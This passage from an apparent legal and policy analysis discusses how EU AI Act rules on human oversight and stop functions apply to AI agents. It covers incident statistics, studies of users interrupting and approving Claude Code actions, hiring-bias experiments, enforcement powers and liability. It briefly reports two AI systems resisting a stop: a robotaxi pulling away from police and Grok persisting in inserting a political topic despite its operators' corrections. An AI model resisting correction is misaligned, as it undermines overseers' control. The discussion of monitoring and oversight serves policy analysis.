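A more serious problem affects the 506. In the instructions, Perez classified harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps because Perez considered the main thing missing to be a duty to take the content down. But Perez also acknowledged there that reliably screening such content before publication is not technically feasible, so someone else could reasonably call many of these gaps technical.

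Perez tested part of this convention. A rule based on it had settled 78 disagreements between the models, and reversing those cases would lower the legal share from 80% to 77% or 68%, depending on how they were reclassified. But the models also applied the convention while coding, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 cases. The legal share would fall to about 41% if all 249 counted as technical, and to about 67% if they were excluded. The claim that authority is usually what is missing therefore depends heavily on how deepfakes are classified.

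The results also vary a great deal by type of harm and type of system:

| Incidents with a missing stop | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
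| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The deployer's duty to suspend use and the authorities' power to order corrections should close some of the legal gaps for high-risk systems. They will do less about deepfakes, since the programs that generate them are not normally high-risk.

### Agents in the incident record

For agentic systems the pattern reverses, with technology missing in 30 of 35 cases. Perez defines "agentic" broadly enough to include self-driving cars and patrolling robots, so this may not mean that software agents are technically hard to stop. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents.

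The technology missing from a vehicle can be quite different from what a recruitment agent needs. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry's trailer because its cameras did not distinguish the white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver died. Stopping the car would have required hazard detection that did not yet exist. The vendor of a recruitment agent has to make its software stop calling the model and the tools, which is much easier. The finding also comes from an exploratory breakdown that Perez had not preregistered, and it relies on the degree of autonomy, one of the least reliable classifications in the study.

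More autonomous systems were stopped more often. Of incidents with agentic systems, 32% ended in a stop, compared with 23% for systems that assist a human decision and 18% for the rest. Institutions may be warier of autonomous systems, or those systems may be more dangerous, but Perez's data do not show which. Systems resisted a stop in only two of 1,213 cases. In one, a robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers in 2025 despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

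### What developers document

An overseer can use a stop function only if it exists and the overseer knows how to find it. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) profiled 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, including its emergency stops, approval requirements and monitoring.

Developers had published nothing on 135 of the 240 safety-related items in the Index, and only four agents came with safety evaluations specific to the agent. The Index lists emergency stops separately from safety, under "autonomy and control", so these figures don't show how many agents lack one. The Index is also based on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence, without tests of how the agents behaved. It therefore can't establish whether the stop a company describes works in use, or whether a company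 has a good one that it never mentions.

The Index covers only general-purpose agents, which excludes products built solely for recruitment. But 13 of the 30 agents it covers are business platforms on which an employer could build a recruitment agent. Such an employer should ask for a demonstration of the stop function before choosing a platform. Asking for written details may not be enough, since only four of the 30 companies commented substantively when the researchers invited them to correct their entries.

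### Users who interrupt their agents

The best evidence that people stop AI systems comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. They could also interrupt the agent while it worked.

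New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users stop approving every step and instead supervise by intervening when something goes wrong.

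That is plausible, and good news for Article 14, because it suggests that people can supervise an agent without approving everything it does. But a simpler explanation for part of the increase is that someone who approves each step can reject a bad action at the prompt, and so has less need to interrupt. The comparison also involves different people, since only those who liked the product enough to keep using it reach 750 sessions.

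Claude itself classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented serious damage, but most of these users were probably just trying to get their work done.

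Recruiters overseeing an agent have less reason to interrupt it than programmers do, and are less likely to notice when they should. A programmer often notices a coding agent's mistake because the program does not work. If a recruitment agent wrongly rejects someone, the harm falls on the applicant, and the recruiter may still see a good shortlist. Almost half of the agent actions in Anthropic's wider data were in software engineering, so the data provide little evidence about hiring.

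Agents can also pause on their own to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks Claude Code did so more often than users interrupted it. These pauses are useful but cannot replace a stop function, because they work only when the model detects its own uncertainty.

### People who approve one action after another

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company later tested what happens when people approve actions individually. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

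Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses a classifier to look for destructive or irreversible actions blocked 89% of the same commands.

This result is striking, but the company tested its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers were also working on somebody else's code in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own database is at stake. Even so, real users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, but it is hard for users to stay alert when nearly everything they confirm is harmless.

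The experiment resembles the "forced error" test that the Spanish supervisor recommends, and an employer could run a similar test with its recruiters. If a recruiter had to approve 400 rejections and their attention faded as quickly as the testers' did, the first 50 applicants would get noticeably more protection than the other 350. The numbers would differ because reading a CV is not the same as reading a computer command, but an employer that relies on approvals ought to measure the difference.

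Anthropic has since made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A recruitment vendor could add a similar check to hold suspicious rejections.

### Recruiters who know that the AI discriminates

Article 14 relies partly on overseers' awareness of their tendency to over-rely on a system. An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre suggests that this awareness has little effect. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of twelve pairs. One group decided alone, another had advice from a "fair"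 AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

People deciding alone favoured women and Germans. Among those advised by the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained. The researchers told the third group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. These participants still followed its advice as much as the others followed the fair AI's, and they chose in a way that was biased against women.

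The professionals often did not follow the AI's recommendation. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, the tendency to follow it too readily. The generic AI still caused discrimination because it tipped enough close decisions in the same direction.

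The researchers also paid participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done at adding numbers or, in the lending version, how much the applicant had repaid in a game. Most would have earned more by following either AI consistently. A recruiter who gets a bonus for each vacancy filled is in a similar position.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A recruiter with that attitude is unlikely to halt a hiring round unless the employer has said in advance that it wants this. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight is not enough and calls for organisational rules and continuous monitoring of outcomes as well.

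Participants in a University of Washington hiring experiment also mirrored the bias in AI recommendations, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. They chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and affiliations on the applications signalled race. Participants chose first without AI, then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

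Both hiring experiments tested whether someone would reject an individual recommendation, the ability in Article 14(4)(d). Neither gave people a stop button or tested whether an overseer who saw the results for a whole group would halt the system under point (e). An overseer may be poor at the first task and reasonably good at the second. The recruiter in the example did not catch each unfair rejection as it went out, but did notice a pattern after 250 rankings. Studies of how often real recruiters notice such patterns, and what kind of display helps them, would be very useful.

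### Blame without control

If overseers miss most faults, giving them formal responsibility may mainly determine who gets the blame. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) reports an argument by Melanie Fink, a professor of European law there, that civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions they make with AI even though they lack the time or understanding to influence them. Fink calls this setting the human up for failure. M. C. Elish had already named the problem in *Moral crumple zones* (2019), comparing the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

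Approvals make cursory review worse because they leave a record that looks like proper oversight. Suppose a recruiter approves 180 rejections but doesn't really read the last hundred files. The log will still show that a human reviewed every case. The vendor can point to it, and so can the managers who gave the recruiter an afternoon to do nine hours of work.

Fink argues that human oversight works best when its goals are clear in advance and match what people do well. People are not good at checking whether an algorithm's output is accurate, but they can listen to someone affected by a decision. An employer might therefore get more useful oversight from a recruiter who hears complaints from rejected applicants and can reopen their cases than from one who approves rejections all day. The complaints could also reveal that the system should be stopped. Fink adds that having a human in the loop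 should not become an excuse for weakening other safeguards.

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies assume people can do the oversight, although the evidence suggests otherwise. Green also argued that rules against "solely" automated decisions offer only superficial protection, since an agency can satisfy them by adding an official who approves everything. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

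Later experiments mostly support Green's first point. The AI Act does better on the second, because a recruitment agent must meet the Act's requirements even with human review. The Act also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which should rule out oversight in name only. But Green's objection still has force where it matters most, because nothing in Article 14 expressly requires the provider, which usually assesses its own system, to test whether overseers catch faults in practice.

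### Moving judgement before and after the run

Baum and colleagues use the term "anticipatory oversight" for their method of setting an agent's rules in advance and inspecting the results afterwards. In their example, an agent handles correspondence for the head of a research group and also declines meetings. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a full calendar, but after a week it is clear that the agent has mostly turned away students who needed supervision. Someone approving the refusals one by one would not have seen this pattern.

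Before the agent starts, the research head writes what the paper calls a normative agenda, which sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back. After the run, the research head looks for patterns, discovers that supervision should have had priority, and changes the agenda. For the recruitment agent, an employer might write that a career break must not lower a score and that the agent may rank candidates but not reject them. Someone would then check the group results every evening.

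Some evidence favours this approach. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to approve single actions, but 39% of the plans the agent presents. These figures do not directly compare vigilance, because people may reject a plan when they prefer another design, not because it is dangerous. Still, they suggest that people engage more with a plan than with a long run of single requests. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also asked for guidance on when to override, which an agenda could supply.

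The approach also has weaknesses. An employer cannot write a rule about a bias it has not thought of, and the evening inspection comes too late for anyone the agent has already rejected. People also carry out the inspection, so it can become as careless as approving prompts. The paper acknowledges that written agendas and inspection records may create an illusion of control, satisfying a regulator without changing what the agent does.

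Anticipatory oversight also has demanding technical conditions. The system must be able to represent reasons and exceptions, not just a flat list of rules. Overseers must be able to compare its actions with the agenda, including patterns across many actions, and changes to the agenda must take effect reliably. Baum and colleagues think that current agents do not meet these conditions in any substantial sense. They argue that companies should postpone using a high-risk agent if it needs anticipatory oversight and the conditions cannot be met. That seems too strict for the recruitment agent if it can only rank applicants and a conventional program enforces the limits on what it may send. The argument is more persuasive for an agent that makes broad judgements with few fixed limits.

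### Whether anticipatory oversight satisfies Article 14

Anticipatory oversight could help satisfy Article 14, but it would not be enough alone. An employer that uses the agent for months can revise its rules between hiring rounds, and those revisions fall within the period of use that Article 14(1) covers. But the overseer must also be able to stop the agent, and revising the rules for later rounds does not stop an agent that is already sending emails.

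Baum and colleagues match their conditions to the abilities listed in Article 14(4). The match is good for monitoring, because a system that shows an overseer patterns across many actions helps them detect anomalies. It is weaker for stopping, because they link the ability to modify the agenda to points (d) and (e), but timely intervention depends on the accompanying safeguards, such as automatic pauses and handovers to a person. A vendor that offered a settings page instead of a stop function would therefore misread the proposal.

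A stronger claim is that Article 14 *requires* anticipatory oversight for agents because live supervision alone cannot be effective. Whether that is true depends on the agent, since Article 14(3) makes oversight proportionate. A recruiter probably doesn't need a written agenda to supervise an agent that ranks thirty applicants a week. If the agent handles thousands of applications a day, it is hard to see how a recruiter could oversee it effectively without deciding beforehand what to look for. Nannini and colleagues similarly argue that any standard implementing Article 14 for agents that carry out many steps alone has to address the oversight gap this autonomy creates.

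The vendor and the employer would share the work. The paper assumes that the employer, as deployer, writes the agenda, and suggests that this could come under Article 26. The employer knows its vacancies and has to decide what should count in a score. But the agenda is useful only if the vendor's software accepts it, enforces it and shows the results. If effective oversight of a particular agent depends on these features, Article 14 requires the vendor to build them. The vendor could also supply a default agenda, which would help a firm with thirty employees that has never written one.

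Baum and colleagues leave open whether an employer that writes an agenda could become a provider by substantially modifying the system. The employer should not become one as long as it stays within settings that the vendor planned for and assessed. But it could if it used the agenda to make the agent start ranking existing staff for dismissal, because that would change the agent's purpose.

The proposal also leaves a gap for most employers, because it covers only one person who writes the rules, supervises the agent and answers for the results. The paper expressly leaves institutions for later work. In a supermarket chain, the head of HR might write the agenda, a recruiter might watch the agent, and an analyst might inspect the scores. If the agenda never mentions career breaks, the recruiter could be blamed for the head of HR's omission. The chain can reduce that risk by recording who approved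 the agenda and who has to change it when an inspection finds a problem.

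## Who enforces the duties and who pays when a stop fails

If neither the supermarket chain nor the vendor stops a faulty recruitment agent, a market surveillance authority can order them to. It can also fine them, but the fines do not go to the applicants the agent wrongly rejected, who have to claim compensation themselves. The EU's new product liability rules will seldom help them. The authorities have had these powers since August 2026, but the stop duty does not apply until December 2027.

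### What an authority can order

An authority can investigate on its own initiative, after a complaint from a rejected applicant, or after an incident report. Articles 79 to 83 cover five situations:

| Article | Situation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | The system presents a risk and breaches the Act | The agent keeps sending queued emails after a recruiter presses stop |
| 80 | The provider says a system is not high-risk and the authority disagrees | The vendor calls ranking applicants a narrow procedural task |
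| 81 | Another member state or the Commission objects to a national measure | France recalls the agent and Germany objects |
| 82 | The system complies but still presents a risk | The agent passes every required test but still disadvantages one group |
| 83 | Formalities are missing | The agent has no CE marking or technical documentation |

According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 79* page, the authority first evaluates whether the system complies, with particular attention to vulnerable groups. If it does not, the company responsible has at most fifteen working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company fails to do so, the authority must restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system on its national market.

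This investigation may be the first outside test of the stop function, because the vendor normally assesses its own agent before sale. The EU's general market surveillance law (European Union, 2024, consolidated text) lets authorities inspect premises unannounced, obtain products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. An official could pose as an employer, open an account, upload 400 invented applications, press stop and see which emails still arrive.

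Equality bodies can help identify discrimination. Under Article 77, as amended in July, they can ask the market surveillance authority for documents about the agent, and the authority must get them from the vendor or employer if necessary.

### Whether an authority can press the button

Perez argues that the Act leaves stopping a running system to private companies, and that no public authority may invoke the built-in stop. This is literally correct, because Article 14 gives the stop to the overseer and no other article lets an official use it. But Perez goes too far in concluding, in a table comparing different laws, that the EU's public powers apply only to a system's availability on the market.

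Under Article 3(16), a recall can consist of disabling a system's use, and Perez acknowledges in a footnote that this extends the authorities' powers to systems in operation. The general market surveillance law, which the AI Act applies to AI systems and their deployers, also lists "rendering it inoperable" among the corrective actions an authority may require. An authority could therefore order the vendor to disable the agent for every customer, or one supermarket chain to disable its copy. Either company would probably use the stop function to comply.

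An authority's order usually takes much longer to stop a system than a stop button does. The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the authority decides, and may then get up to fifteen more to comply. An agent that sends twenty rejections an hour, eight hours a day, would send 4,000 rejections in those 25 working days. In an urgent case, the authority can skip the prior hearing and set a much shorter deadline, but it still has to learn about the problem and evaluate the system.

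These orders also do not clearly reach the companies that supply the agent's tools. An authority can order the vendor to stop using the email service, but the AI Act does not regulate the service itself as an operator. As a last resort against a serious risk, the authority can have internet companies restrict access to the vendor's website. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, this could lock recruiters out of their stop button while the agent kept working. Perez proposes an emergency power to order a halt at the infrastructure level, which could close this gap if it covered tool suppliers as well as cloud companies.

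### Stop provisions in forty instruments

Perez's survey of forty AI governance instruments covers laws, international principles, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding stop requirement, meaning a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the capacity to halt. Only three of the seven apply to a running system: Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, the EU AI Act and an older Korean law, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The other four (a Californian law, two sets of Chinese rules and Korea's newer AI act) apply to a service or its use, for example through suspension of the service.

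Under the older Korean law, the head of any central government agency can require a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the responsible minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company may not have one to activate. The EU, by contrast, requires the function but gives no official the right to trigger it. The Korean power would not help with the recruitment agent, because discrimination does not threaten anyone's life or body.

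The figure of seven out of forty understates how common stop rules are. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which Perez counts as having a binding stop requirement. Perez also leaves out laws on existing activities that now use AI, such as the vehicle codes that let a regulator take driverless cars off the road. The finding that only three instruments cover a running system is more informative, but it also excludes those laws.

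### Which agents the AI Office supervises

Under the amended rules on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the AI Office alone supervises a system when the same provider, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. A national authority supervises the recruitment agent in the example, because the vendor built it on another company's model. If the model company sold its own recruitment agent, the AI Office would supervise it. The rule also covers many well-known agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, though few of them are high-risk.

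The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model. It could therefore supervise a recruitment agent built into a very large jobs network. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

The rule for companies that make both the model and the system has exceptions for Annex I products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. Because the heating network is critical infrastructure, national authorities still supervise the AI that runs it, even if one company made both the model and the system.

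Most deployers remain under national supervision, so one failed stop can involve two authorities. If the supermarket chain bought its agent from the model company, the AI Office would examine the stop button and a national authority would examine the recruiters' training. The national authority can ask the AI Office to act, but the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. If the national authority is investigating an independent vendor and cannot get information about the model, the AI Office must supply the relevant information within 30 days. National authorities have no equivalent way to get information about tools.

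The AI Office has the same corrective powers as a national authority, so it too can order a company to make a system inoperable. If the company ignores an order, the amendment also lets the Office charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

Article 93 separately lets the Commission require the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Perez notes that a maker that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act defines recall only for AI systems, so it is unclear what recalling a model involves. A company can switch off a model it serves from its own computers, but it cannot retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

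### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authority of the member state where they occurred, or to the AI Office if that is the supervisor. It must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than these deadlines:

| Incident | Latest report |
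|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, including breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

If the fault with career breaks puts women at a disadvantage, it is probably a serious incident, because EU law prohibits indirect sex discrimination in hiring. The fifteen days for reporting it can start when the deployer becomes aware of it. If the supermarket chain takes two weeks to tell the vendor, the vendor may have only one day left to report.

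Article 73 does not require reporting a stop failure that causes no serious harm. An authority may therefore never learn of a broken button that a recruiter discovers during a drill. The vendor must still repair the button, but has to notify the authority only if the agent presents a risk.

After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The recruitment vendor can halt the agent immediately if doing so preserves the agent's records, but it should report the incident before installing a patch. Reporting first need not delay the repair much, because Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall if nothing else would remove a serious risk.

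### Fines for providers, deployers and suppliers

The maximum fine is the same for a vendor that supplies no stop function and an employer that assigns nobody competent to use it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* page, Article 99 sets it at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower amount applies to small and medium-sized companies and to the slightly larger "small mid-caps". A small vendor with €20 million in turnover could be fined up to €600,000, and a supermarket chain with €10 billion up to €300 million.

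Actual fines will depend on the number of people affected, the damage, negligence, cooperation with the authority and the company's precautions. An employer that has regularly practised using the stop function can expect more leniency than one that has never tried it. Each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined, so a city council might pay nothing for failings that could get a company fined.

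Article 99 does not list a provider's failure to report incidents among the breaches that carry this maximum fine, so national law determines the penalty. The AI Office, however, can fine the companies it supervises up to that maximum for any breach.

The July amendment added a fine for breaching Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers. The fine applies to the "obligations of providers and operators" under that paragraph. The Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. The recruitment vendor and the company that makes its general-purpose model are both providers, and the company whose agent verifies degrees is the provider of that agent. A company that only supplies email is not an operator.

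The email company probably faces no fine, because courts generally interpret penalties narrowly and the opening paragraph of Article 99 also refers to infringements by operators. An authority could still reasonably argue that the legislators meant to penalise both sides of the agreement, since Article 25(4) puts the duty on both. If the email company refuses to sign, the vendor risks a fine for using the company's service without an agreement.

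Article 25(4) requires a vendor and its supplier to specify the necessary assistance in writing, so a supplier does not necessarily breach it when its cancel command fails, even if the supplier counts as a provider. If the supplier promised a working command and did not deliver one, the vendor's main remedy is to sue for breach of contract.

### Which losses product liability covers

The law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* explains that the revised Product Liability Directive extends the EU's strict liability rules to software and AI. Under these rules, an injured person does not have to prove the manufacturer was careless. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products sold after that date.

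The claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Under Article 10 of the directive, however, a court must presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, though the manufacturer can try to disprove it. A missing stop function could trigger this presumption, but only once Article 14 of the AI Act applies to the system. An older agent that is exempt from Article 14 does not breach it by lacking a stop button.

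The directive covers three kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes.

Losing the chance of a job is not on the directive's list of compensable damage. Under its preamble, discrimination and pure economic loss should not trigger liability by themselves. A rejected applicant could claim only if the rejection caused something on the list, such as depression diagnosed by a doctor, and it would be hard to prove that one email caused it. Only natural persons can claim, so the supermarket chain cannot use the directive to recover its own losses.

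The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have been more useful to the applicants. It covered fault-based claims for any damage that national law recognises, including discrimination. In some cases, a court would have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI's output. This presumption could apply to faults such as a provider's failure to design a high-risk system for effective human oversight, or a deployer's failure to suspend or interrupt its use when required. DLA Piper reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, notably because national laws differed so much, and has not proposed a replacement.

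### Claims against the employer

Rejected applicants will usually have to rely on discrimination or data protection law. Under EU sex discrimination law, an employer can be liable without fault, and it has to disprove discrimination once the applicant has shown facts that suggest it. A chart of the agent's scores by group would be strong evidence, but applicants may struggle to get it. Someone who spent a career break travelling may have no discrimination claim.

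The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, could help that applicant. Nannini and colleagues note that recruitment agents come under Article 22, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The supermarket chain let its agent send rejections without approval, so it would need to show that one of the article's exceptions applied. An applicant can claim compensation for a breach, including for distress, but must prove actual damage.

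### Three ways a stop can fail

If the vendor sold the agent without a stop function, it has breached Article 14. The authority can fine the vendor and order it to add a stop function or withdraw the agent. The rejected applicants can still claim against the employer, but they have no product liability claim. In the heating network case, by contrast, a resident scalded because the operator had no way to halt the AI could rely on the presumption of defect. The resident would still have to show that the defect caused the injury, but courts must presume this if the injury is typical of such a defect.

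Suppose instead that the button works, but the supermarket chain never showed its recruiters how to use it. The chain, not the vendor, has then breached Article 26 and risks a fine. The lack of training does not make the agent defective, unless the vendor's instructions failed to explain the button properly. The directive makes manufacturers and certain others in the supply chain liable, but not companies that only use a product. A resident injured because nobody in the heating control room knew how to stop the AI would therefore have to sue the operator under national law and usually prove negligence. The applicants' position hardly changes, because a discrimination claim against the chain does not depend on why the agent kept running.

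A tool may also cause the failure. Suppose the email service confirms that it has cancelled ten scheduled rejections, but sends them the next morning anyway. The authority will look first to the vendor, because the vendor's system did not fully halt. The vendor can show that it tested the cancel command and had a written promise that the command would work, which should at least reduce any fine.

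If a similar fault injured someone in the heating example, the directive could make both the AI's manufacturer and the supplier of the faulty service liable. The directive counts a connected digital service as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer integrated it or agreed to the connection. The injured person could then claim the full amount from either company. If the network's operator had connected the service without the manufacturer's consent, the injured person could not use this route.

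The ten applicants would again have to claim against the supermarket chain. The chain could try to recover what it paid from the vendor, and the vendor from the email company. Standard software contracts often limit such claims to a year's fees or less, so the chain may bear most of the cost of a fault in a service it did not choose.
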